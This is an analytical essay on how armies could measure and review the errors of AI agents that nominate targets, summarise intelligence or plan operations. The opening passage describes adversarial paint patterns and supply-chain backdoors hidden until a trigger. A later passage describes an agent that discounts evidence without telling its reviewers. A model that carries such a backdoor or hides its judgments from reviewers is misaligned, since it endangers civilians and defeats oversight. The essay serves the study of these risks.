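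The formula's last assumption is that the inputs are a random sample, and an enemy can deliberately violate it. Suppose a certain pattern of paint makes the agent mistake a bus for an army truck, and one vehicle in 100,000 carries that pattern. A test on 3,000 vehicles has only about a 3% chance of including one. An enemy who discovered the pattern and wanted the army to attack civilians could paint it on every bus in the town. Khlaaf and West point out that armies that build on commercial models are also exposed to weaknesses in the commercial supply chain, where an attacker could tamper with a model's data or parameters. For example, an attacker could train in a flaw that stays hidden until a chosen signal appears, and more random testing would be very unlikely to find it.

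These problems need different remedies. More varied trials help with changing conditions, and repeated testing helps with updates. Starting each trial with an empty memory would make the trials closer to independent, but they would no longer show how the agent behaves late in a long shift. A larger *n* does little about unlisted failures or enemies. For those, an army has to restrict the agent's access and employ people to attack it, but neither measure produces an error rate that a rule could cite.

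### Whether civilian thresholds fit military AI

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue that military AI should have to meet thresholds like those that govern nuclear plants and other systems whose failure can kill. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk, which is the engineer's job, from deciding how much risk to accept, which in a democracy falls to the public and its representatives. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life.

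Khlaaf and West think AI companies have taken over the second job. They say the companies cite an arms race with China to justify fast adoption, and offer general tests of a model's abilities in place of established safety engineering. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against requirements for its use and have no general test for vehicles. On this view, a good score on puzzles is no evidence that a model can gather intelligence or find targets. The failed assumptions support this point, since even a test on the right task may not predict how well the agent performs in a different town.

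Khlaaf and West also reject human performance as a threshold, unlike most people who defend an outcome-based standard. They argue that AI failures differ distinctly and unpredictably from human failures. That is a good reason not to rely on a comparison of averages alone. They also argue that safety concerns the harm a system does while pursuing its purpose, not how well it achieves that purpose. This distinction is clear for a nuclear power station, which can produce plenty of electricity and still leak radiation. It is much less clear for target nomination, where a wrong nomination is both a failure at the task and the harm itself.

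As Khlaaf and West note, Starr's methods did not compare machines with people because human labour could not replace a nuclear reactor. Staff can replace an agent that nominates targets, and they will if the army rejects it. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce risk because surgeons make many mistakes. Suppose a rule in the town limits any AI system to 1 wrong nomination in 1,000. The agent gets 2 in 100 wrong, so it fails, and the job returns to staff who get 4 in 100 wrong. Khlaaf and West could answer that the staff should have to meet the same threshold. That would be consistent, but then neither the agent nor the staff could nominate anything. An absolute threshold protects civilians only if the army can meet it or is willing to stop attacking.

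It is also hard to prove that a system meets a civilian threshold. Where testing is not enough, civilian engineers turn to evidence about the design, but there is little such evidence for a language-model agent. An army that applied civilian practice strictly could hardly use such an agent wherever a failure would count as catastrophic. Khlaaf and West accept this consequence, since they think many AI systems would be unsafe for military use under established principles. But military practice has not always been as strict as civilian practice. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often had lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology while protection from a system's own faults favours simple designs.

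### Targets for narrow tasks

The main reply to this pessimism is that armies can set targets for small, well-defined tasks, even if nobody can set one for a whole agent. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, defends a version of this reply in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that it is possible to quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that an organisation that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk that measurement would have revealed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that there is no universal limit, and write that the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. They complain that people had kept citing them for fixed numbers they had never given.

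In the town, the army could replace the agent for one task with a separate program that only checks whether a vehicle carries a red cross or red crescent. The program would have no memory and no other tools. The army could keep it unchanged and use it only in daylight on roads like those in the test. Each image would be a separate trial with a clear right answer, so 3,000 trials without an error would be good evidence of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. This would deal with most of the failed assumptions, although an enemy could still try to find a way to fool the program.

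However, a system can do well on each narrow task and still be unreliable as a whole. Khlaaf and West warn that errors accumulate when the output of one AI system feeds into the next. If an attack depends on five steps, each wrong 1 time in 100, and the errors are independent, about 5 attacks in 100 will include at least one error. If one mistake makes the next more likely, the total can't be calculated from the five separate rates alone. The army would have to test the whole chain, which has all the difficulties that the narrow tasks avoided. Narrowing the task also removes much of the reason for using an agent, its ability to pursue goals its builders did not anticipate.

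Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when nobody can prove a strict reliability target in advance, society could set a lower one for the start of a system's working life and openly treat that choice as a political decision about acceptable risk. The army could learn more about an agent that nominates targets by using it, but if it attacks what the agent nominates, each failure it records harms civilians. It could more safely run the agent alongside the staff for a time without acting on the agent's list. At 50 nominations a week, 3,000 trials would take a little over a year, if someone could establish what each vehicle had been.

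## What counts as an error in intelligence and planning

Every error rate in the town example depends on someone eventually finding out what each vehicle was. Testers call an independent record of the right answers "ground truth". An outcome-based standard requires ground truth, but some military tasks never produce it.

In vehicle recognition, the agent's answers can often be checked against known ones. An army can drive its own trucks and a few hired vans past the cameras, write down the order, and compare the agent's answers with the list. But identifying a vehicle correctly may not establish whether it is a lawful target. A civilian lorry full of shells can be one, even though its load doesn't show from outside.

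There is seldom ground truth about a person's identity or intent. A man digging beside a road at night could be burying a bomb or mending a pipe, and if a drone kills him, nobody can ask him which. Israeli intelligence staff reportedly found Lavender 90% accurate by checking its names by hand, so the figure measured how often the system agreed with analysts, who may have made the same mistakes. Davidovic also points out that information stored in an agent's memory may lead it to respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer. The observer can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or had more information. Testers could save the agent's memory at each decision, but they would still need to know which answer was right.

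A staff offers its commander alternative plans, called courses of action. There is never a full set of right answers for them, because the commander carries out only one plan and nobody learns how the others would have gone.

### Why the record is missing

An attack can destroy the evidence that would show whether it was a mistake. In September 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State (ISIS) bombed two buildings in Mosul and posted a video that described them as a car-bomb factory. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) reports that they were the homes of Basim Razzo, an account manager at a telecommunications company, and his brother. The bombs killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew, and the coalition did not count them as civilians until Khan and Gopal raised the case. Razzo survived and recognised the houses in the video. If nobody in either house had survived,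 the main record of the attack would have been the coalition's own video and its description of the target.

The second obstacle is that nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. If the agent in the town predicts an ambush on the northern road, the commander may send his convoy another way. No ambush then takes place, whether or not the enemy was waiting, so a correct warning can look exactly like a false alarm. Nominations have the same problem. Vehicles that the officers decline to attack drive away, so the army may learn how many of its attacks were wrong but not how many enemy trucks it let go. A wargame can play out the rejected choice, but the result depends on its designers' assumptions.

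A sound plan can also end badly. Suppose the staff choose a route with a 5% chance of an ambush over one with a 30% chance, and the enemy attacks the convoy anyway. The staff chose correctly, but an inquiry into the deaths will probably judge them more harshly than if the convoy had arrived. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision, made on the same information, as worse when it turns out badly. The same bias leads people to excuse bad decisions when they turn out well, such as the earlier officer's order to strike a truck without watching his footage.

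Outcome bias can make later work worse. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, describe how intelligence agencies react when politicians attack them over a well-known failure. The easiest response is to avoid repeating the last mistake, which only changes how readily analysts raise the alarm. If the army punished the agent's developers for one missed ambush, the developers could avoid another miss by making the agent warn of an ambush every night, but its warnings would then be useless.

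Supporters of an outcome-based standard can reply that bad luck evens out when a system is judged by its average over many cases. That works for vehicles, but there are too few plans to judge planners this way. By the same kind of calculation used for error rates, an army would need about 350 plans from each of two planners, all of similar difficulty, to reliably distinguish a 70% success rate from a 60% one.

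### Who counted the dead in northern Iraq

Even counts of deaths, which seem easier to make than counts of good plans, depend on who makes them, as the dispute over the coalition's air strikes shows. According to the coalition, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about 1 in 157, while Khan and Gopal found that 1 in 5 had.

The coalition relied mainly on aerial video and its own strike log, and did not routinely send investigators to the ground. The journalists visited all 103 sites in three areas of northern Iraq that they had identified as hit by air strikes while ISIS was in control. They interviewed witnesses, searched the wreckage for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, compared satellite images, and mapped each neighbourhood door to door.

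The journalists then gave the coalition the coordinates of the 103 strikes. Air force analysts accepted a strike as probably the coalition's if it lay within 50 metres of one in their log, which left 30 strikes. Six of those had killed at least 21 civilians in total. A 600-metre limit included 65 strikes, 15 of which had killed at least 54 civilians in total. The journalists had reason to distrust the 50-metre limit, because the log put the nearest strike 600 metres from a water plant in the town of Qaiyara, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. The wider limit more than doubles the number of dead, but the share of strikes that killed civilians stays near 1 in 5.

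That share is uncertain. If the 30 strikes were a random sample, 6 deadly ones would be compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 39%. Even 8% is about 12 times the official rate, but the official rate covers all of Iraq, while the survey covered three built-up areas where bombs may have been more likely to kill civilians. Comparing figures for one place avoids this problem. In downtown Qaiyara, Khan and Gopal found that 13 of 40 air strikes by the coalition and the Iraqi air force had killed civilians, 43 in total. The coalition acknowledged one civilian death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force acknowledged none.

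Neither count separates bystanders from mistaken targets. The journalists found an ISIS target near about a third of the deadly strikes and could find none near about half. That suggests misidentification in roughly 1 in 10 of all strikes, but failing to find a target months later does not prove there was none. In one case, an informant had seen an ISIS mortar under some trees near a family's house. Fighters moved it before the coalition bombed the house and killed five of the family. A reviewer would mark the informant's report correct but the strike wrong.

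Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the American air forces in the region, told the journalists that they were asking for "ground truth" and that this would require both the view from the air and accounts from the ground. The coalition had not publicly responded to the journalists' findings three weeks after publication, according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017).

This matters for any rule based on a measured error rate. If the rule had allowed civilian deaths in at most 1 strike in 100, the campaign would have met the limit by the coalition's count but exceeded it by the journalists'. Developers who scored targeting software against the coalition's early records would also have counted the choice of Razzo's house as correct.

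### Scoring forecasts

Events settle forecasts more often than they settle other kinds of intelligence judgment. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)².

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability given, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Imagine that enemy trucks use the northern road on 7 of 10 nights, and that three forecasters gave a probability for each night:

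| Forecaster | Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 90% every night | (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 | 0.25 |
| Staff | 70% every night | (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 | 0.21 |
| Scout | 90% on the 7 nights, 20% on the other 3 | (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.2²) / 10 | 0.019 |

The agent and the staff both expected trucks every night and were each right 7 times, but the agent was so overconfident that it scored no better than if it had guessed 50% every night. The staff are perfectly calibrated, because what they call 70% likely happens 70% of the time, but their forecasts don't help a commander who has to pick a night. Only the scout discriminates, meaning that the scout gives higher probabilities on the nights when trucks come.

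Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made over about six years. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, and their calibration improved when the researchers changed forecasts of 75% to 90% and forecasts of 90% to 100%. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013, and again found very good calibration and underconfidence.

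So at least some intelligence work can meet a numerical standard. But the 1,514 forecasts were only 39% of the judgments in the reports that the first study covered. The study left out the roughly one quarter of judgments that explained something, such as the cause of a past event, and the 15% that were conditional forecasts. It also left out forecasts without a number and, in its main results, the fifth of numerical forecasts whose outcome was ambiguous. Including the ambiguous ones with partial scores raised the average only to 0.090, so vague wording does not explain the good result. Leaving out the conditional forecasts matters more, because planners depend on them. For example, analysts may forecast that the enemy will withdraw if the army closes a bridge, but the army can test this only by closing the bridge.

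Tetlock and Mellers question how much such scores prove. A good Brier score is easier to get for the weather in Phoenix, where it rarely changes, than in St. Louis. If trucks used the northern road on 99 nights in 100, an agent that always gave a 99% probability would score about 0.01 without any information about particular nights. The Canadian scores were 0.01 or lower more than half the time, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts rated their difficulty only afterwards, when hindsight can make an event seem more predictable than it was. The Brier score also penalizes a missed war and a false alarm equally, although the first usually does far more damage. An army could weight the two errors differently, but it would have to decide how much worse a missed war is, which no test can determine.

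Reports that express likelihood in words instead of numbers are even harder to score. One comparison tested American intelligence reports against a prediction market, where analysts bet on events. Readers first had to turn the reports' wording into probabilities. According to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, those probabilities closely matched the readers' own opinions, so the scores may have reflected those opinions as well as the reports.

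### Errors that show in the work itself

A reader can find some errors by comparing a summary with its source, without knowing what happened in the war. Suppose a patrol writes that it "possibly" saw four lorries near the school, and the agent's summary lists four army lorries. Adding "army" makes an unsupported claim, and dropping "possibly" misstates the patrol's confidence. The summary also omits the school, which could get people killed. These are errors even if the lorries turn out to belong to the army.

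American intelligence agencies already judge their analysts' work this way. A 2004 reform law, passed after the 11 September 2001 attacks and the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons, required standards of proper analysis (Belfer Center, 2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Director approved them again in June 2023 (ODNI, *IC Analytic Standards*).

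The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also lists nine standards of tradecraft, including describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions, and considering alternatives. Only the eighth concerns accuracy, and it calls for "the most accurate judgments and assessments possible" given the information available. This is what the law of war calls an obligation of conduct, so an analyst can meet it and still be wrong.

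The directive also gives probability words fixed meanings. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. A fixed scale helps prevent such misunderstandings and lets people check later how often events described as "likely" occurred.

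Expert scoring has its own problem because experts disagree. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, had 15 people rate 64 invented intelligence reports with a scoring guide based on the directive. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single rater was 0.37, which counts as poor. Averaging the ratings of three people raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. The raters were humanities researchers with two hours of training, so professionals might do better, but real reports are harder to judge. If an army licensed an agent on one officer's rating, the decision would depend heavily on which officer it asked. Using several raters makes the score more consistent, but doesn't show that reports with high scores are more often right.

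### Good procedure and human judgment

Directive 203 regulates the reasoning in a report, not who or what writes it, so it is not a precedent for a procedural requirement, even though it sets standards for how analysts work. Although the directive refers to analysts, most of its tradecraft standards describe the finished report. An agent's report could name its sources, give probabilities and discuss alternatives just as a person's could.

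A defender of human judgment could answer that these features are weaker evidence of careful thought in software's work than in an analyst's, because a language model can write a fluent paragraph on alternatives that had no effect on its conclusion. That is a good reason to check an agent's claims against its sources and to test whether its conclusions change when the evidence does. It is a weaker reason to require a human author, since analysts can also add alternatives after making up their minds.

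*Assessing Estimative Accuracy* argues that scoring intelligence estimates is more feasible and more desirable than most people think, and its argument covers judgments about the present as well as forecasts. The Canadian results support this. An army could require an agent to give a probability for every forecast, store it, and have someone else record the outcome. It could do the same for many judgments about identity if it were willing to send people to check them.

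No such measure covers plans that nobody carried out. Supporters of an outcome-based standard therefore cannot show that the system does less unlawful harm in planning than people do. Nor can anyone show that the staff do less harm, because their plans have no better record. Whether agents may be used in planning then depends on the default rule. Admitting only systems with proven results would keep them out, while excluding only systems with proven faults would let them in. Not knowing the results gives an army a reason to be cautious about replacing its staff, but it does not show that human judgment is better.

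### What tests of language models have found

Three evaluations from 2026 apply these substitutes to language models. The closest to military planning is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026), by a team mostly from the company Scale AI. *MA-Bench* tested twenty models on ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. The models had to write a mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before proposing a plan. Experts wrote 1,257 criteria, each a requirement to meet or a mistake to avoid, and another language model graded the analyses against them.

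The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. The models in the main comparison included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer. They were especially bad at identifying what information the commander would need before deciding. Omissions made up 60% of the failures to meet a requirement, while wrong or unsupported content made up less than 2%.

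The last figure doesn't mean that the models rarely invent things, because a model usually fails a requirement to mention something by leaving it out. The grader also never saw the original documents, so it could miss an invented fact unless the experts had listed that mistake. The models made the listed mistakes, such as treating a moderately confident claim as established, about a quarter of the time. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, 3.1 per analysis, but came fifth in covering the required points. Which model is better depends on how much worse a false statement is than an omission, and the benchmark's scoring weights reflect a judgment about that.

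*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945. There is no record of how these battles would have ended under a model's plan, so the researchers scored the plans against a list of criteria and lawyers' notes on the law of war. Plans from small models of the kind that could run on equipment in the field broke the law in nearly 70% of cases at worst, while those from the leading commercial models mostly complied. The researchers had used a language model to settle conflicts between historical sources before human experts reviewed the cases, so a model helped to write the record used for scoring.

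The third evaluation, *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), tests models on the work of analysts who investigate hacking. According to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), models did adequately at sorting 488 articles by relevance. They got worse as the work moved from sorting to searching and writing, and none met the analysts' standard for identifying who was behind a complicated attack. Some of the models were of GPT-4's generation, so newer ones may do better. But the decline is consistent with how the tasks differ, since analysts can often agree on whether an article is relevant but seldom know for certain who carried out an attack.

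These scores are not yet enough to decide whether a model should replace a planning staff. The four planners who checked the grading in MA-Bench agreed only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The benchmark also includes no analyses written by people, so it is unknown whether an ordinary staff with the same documents and the same 3,000-word limit would meet more or fewer than 62% of the requirements.

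## Whether a human in the process makes errors rarer

Most of the scores and error rates so far describe software working alone. In an army, an officer would usually review the output before anyone acted on it. Whether this review makes mistakes rarer depends on how many wrong outputs the officer notices, how many correct ones he rejects, and whether he sees the evidence that would reveal a mistake.

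### What a reviewer can add

Testers can score an agent only on situations they thought of, while a person can also use knowledge from outside the test. An officer in the invented town may know about a funeral that afternoon, which would explain why thirty vehicles are moving in a column. He may also doubt a result because it looks odd. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives examples in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) of software that misidentified a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine when they were at unusual angles. Few people would have made those mistakes, although image recognition has improved since then. Overturned vehicles, which are rare on ordinary roads, are common on a battlefield.

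A person can also stop the system, which matters most when the agent keeps repeating one error. Suppose an officer notices 1 wrong nomination in 10. After 20 errors of the same kind, there is an 88% chance that he has noticed at least one and can suspend the agent. This assumes that his chance of noticing each error is independent of whether he noticed the others. If a paint pattern fools both him and the agent, he may miss all 20.

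The case against human review is that people with little time approve what the machine proposes. Reviewing 500 nominations a week at ten minutes each takes 83 hours, about the working week of two officers. Armies buy such software partly to save that time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that American units using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Sources said that Lavender's reviews took 20 seconds each, though Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong. At that speed, 500 nominations would take less than three hours. If the officers approve everything, the review only delays the attacks and falsely reassures commanders.

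### A simple model of review

Let *e* be the share of the agent's nominations that are wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The errors that remain, as a share of the original list, are

*e*(1 − *c*).

With *e* at 2% and *c* at one half, the remaining rate is 1%. As *c* approaches zero, the review does nothing.

Reviewers also veto correct nominations. If *v* is the share of correct nominations they veto, the share of approved nominations that are wrong is

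*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *v*)].

For a list of 1,000 nominations, 20 of them wrong, three invented officers would get these results:

| Officer | Errors caught | Correct nominations vetoed | Civilian vehicles attacked | Military vehicles let go | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Checks carefully | 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 1.1% |
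| Vetoes at random | 50% | 50% | 10 | 490 | 2.0% |

The officer who vetoes at random spares ten civilian vehicles only because he halves the number of attacks. If the army asks the agent for more targets to replace the vetoed ones, that benefit disappears. Review lowers the share of wrong attacks only if *c* is greater than *v*, so the officer must be able to tell wrong nominations from right ones.

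Even the careful officer lets 49 military vehicles go to spare 10 civilian ones. That may be worthwhile if the military vehicles carry food and will be back tomorrow, but less so if they carry rockets that will hit a town that night.

An officer who can only remove vehicles from a list cannot increase the number of wrong attacks, but one who can also substitute his own targets may. The *Vincennes* crew had this power when they misidentified the airliner. Suppose an officer replaces every error he catches with a correct target, but also replaces a share *r* of the correct nominations with wrong ones. The error rate is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*. With *e* at 2% and *c* at one half, the review increases the error rate once *r* exceeds about 1%. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.2%, that limit falls to about 0.1%. A reviewer who can substitute targets therefore has to become more reliable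 as the agent does.

### How people respond to advice about targets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants did ten timed rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of the timed rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

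Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds that allowed it. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

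However, changing an answer is an error only if the advice is wrong. The participants had also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the untimed practice rounds, where guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to reject advice, so the experiment is better evidence about novices than about trained reviewers.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. The rates were 8.3% and 18.2% when counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting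 for differences between the groups. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of *c*. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the public 52%. If their first answers in the timed rounds were equally accurate, about 69% of the cadets' answers and 34% of the public's would still have been right after some people switched to the wrong advice. With an agent that errs 2% of the time, reviewers like the cadets would reduce the error rate to about 0.6%, and reviewers like the public to about 1.3%.

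Officers in the field might well do worse. The cadets answered before they saw the AI's answer, whereas an officer who starts from a nomination has no independent answer to compare it with. The AI was also wrong about half the time, which would keep anyone alert, while the agent in the town is wrong in 2 of every 100 nominations. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. So *c* may fall as *e* falls. If the agent improved from 2 errors in 100 to 1, and officers who used to catch half of its errors stopped checking, the rate of uncaught errors would still be 1%.

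The cadet study is less useful for estimating *v* because it seems to greatly exaggerate how often people rejected correct advice. It reports that both groups did so in about 45% of the counted rounds, and concludes that they distrusted good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. But the 516 rounds counted for the cadets are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

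Other studies differ on how much people defer to machines. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants tried to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. This may be partly because people trust software to recognise a fighter but not to make a moral judgment. The field study's evidence on deference also comes from participants' written reasons, and people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

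The closest research on human review of language-model agents is civilian. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking the recorded steps of an agent's work. People missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An army that judged such a display by its officers' confidence would wrongly conclude that it had made their reviews more accurate.

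*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. None of the experiments described here measured officers reviewing real nominations. An army could measure *c* by secretly adding its own hired vans to the list and counting how many the officers caught, provided that it removed the ones they missed before any attack.

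### When the machine does better alone

The town's agent makes half as many errors as the staff, so the most relevant experiments are those in which the machine outperforms the person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields. To compare different tasks, it expressed each result as *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

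The average combines gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

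In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked at newer experiments with generative AI, which includes language models. They again found that combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. The second comparison also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results.

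This is strong evidence that adding a person doesn't always help, but weaker evidence that reviewers would increase wrongful attacks. Many of these experiments measured accuracy, which counts a wrong veto and a wrong approval equally. An officer who can only veto attacks on vehicles could make the combination less accurate by wrongly sparing many trucks, and still save civilians.

Dividing the work between a person and an agent may work better than having the person repeat all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations performed better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this doesn't prove the division caused the better results. In the town, the agent could identify vehicles while an officer checked for things it cannot detect, such as whether a funeral or an evacuation was under way.

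### The Patriot accidents

An alert reviewer may not be enough to prevent errors if the army expects the machine to be right. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, including the crew of the British Tornado, in two friendly-fire accidents. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error by an automated decision aid. The crews' established practice of relying on the automatic settings by default made matters worse.

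We can't estimate *c* from the accidents, because individual disasters don't provide an error rate. Kahn and colleagues warn that if an army's commanders write procedures that call for more trust in a system than it deserves, the commanders are at fault, and better-trained operators may not correct the problem.

### Cummings's case for certification

Cummings concludes from failures like these that armies should certify weapons instead of insisting on what she calls an "illusory" concept of human control. One of her examples is from 1994, when fighters shot down two Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. A controller on an American radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same plane did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors. She doubts that anyone can exercise meaningful control amid time pressure, poor information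 and fear.

Her alternative has two layers. At the strategic layer, senior people decide in advance which targets are lawful and under what conditions to attack them. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the army must prove that the weapon identifies and engages those targets better than people would in similar circumstances. In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this test for well-mapped buildings and bridges. In 2019 she thought machine vision was far too unreliable for moving or unexpected targets, and she wanted people to keep control in those cases until it improved.

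The proposal keeps human judgment but moves it to a calmer moment, which should help but is no guarantee. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The weapon was guided, but analysts working from faulty maps had supplied the wrong coordinates, and the review process missed the mistake. Cummings includes this case herself and accepts that the strategic layer can fail.

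The limits of testing make the design layer even harder for a language-model agent. Cummings acknowledged that engineers could not predict when machine vision would fail. She has not extended her argument to language models, and Davidovic cites a 2025 paper of hers titled *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*.

### Davidovic's case against nominal judgment

Davidovic argues that language-model agents also weaken review by taking over initiative and interpretation. An older system asks for human input at points its designers fixed, whereas an agent can decide whether to ask an officer, send another drone or accept a lower level of confidence. If it has a record of shade from trees changing a vehicle's apparent colour, it may discount the colour this time and carry on without telling anyone. Even when there is a written rule about when to consult a human, the language model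 has to interpret it.

She requires, at minimum, that human judgment be a key part of the explanation for an attack, though a person need not make every decision. How evidence is chosen and read usually explains why an army struck one vehicle and not another. If an agent both chooses and reads the evidence, she concludes, the officer's approval explains very little about why the attack happened.

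One objection is that people exercised judgment when they built and tested the agent. Davidovic agrees that judgment can come early, but thinks it can also be too remote from the agent's actions. The agent keeps revising its sub-goals, so it may end up doing something that neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's explain.

Critics can also say that people could monitor the agent while it works. She takes this more seriously, and grants that true oversight would satisfy some people who call for human judgment. But the agent processes too much information for a person to follow, so another AI system would have to monitor it, and that system would also have to interpret events. The human supervisors would then be judging whether the software was working as expected, rather than whether a vehicle is a lawful target. She leaves open whether this kind of supervision could be enough.

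The objection closest to current practice is that a military officer still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with the example of a prosecutor who charges an innocent man. A police officer had told her that someone like the accused was near the scene and that the accused owned the right type of gun, but left out that he had an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor signed the charges, but the mistake happened mainly because of how the police officer selected the evidence.

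The analogy shows how a careful decision-maker can fail, but human staff also select evidence for their commanders, so it supports giving reviewers independent access to the evidence more directly than it supports rejecting agents. In the model, *c* cannot exceed the share of errors that the officer could detect from what he sees. If the agent's summary hides the cause of 60% of its errors, even a perfect reviewer catches only 40% of them, and an error rate of 2% falls only to 1.2%. Opening the original footage would raise that limit but use up much of the time the agent saved.

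The argument also doesn't show that every approval is empty. If an officer with the raw footage removes half of the wrong nominations, the vehicles he removes survive in large part because of his judgment. Davidovic needs the further claim that people reviewing the output of data fusion will rarely be able to do this. The studies of people checking agents' work give that claim some support, but nobody has tested it in an army. She accepts that human control can reduce risk in simpler cases, such as object-recognition software that identifies targets for one-way attack drones.

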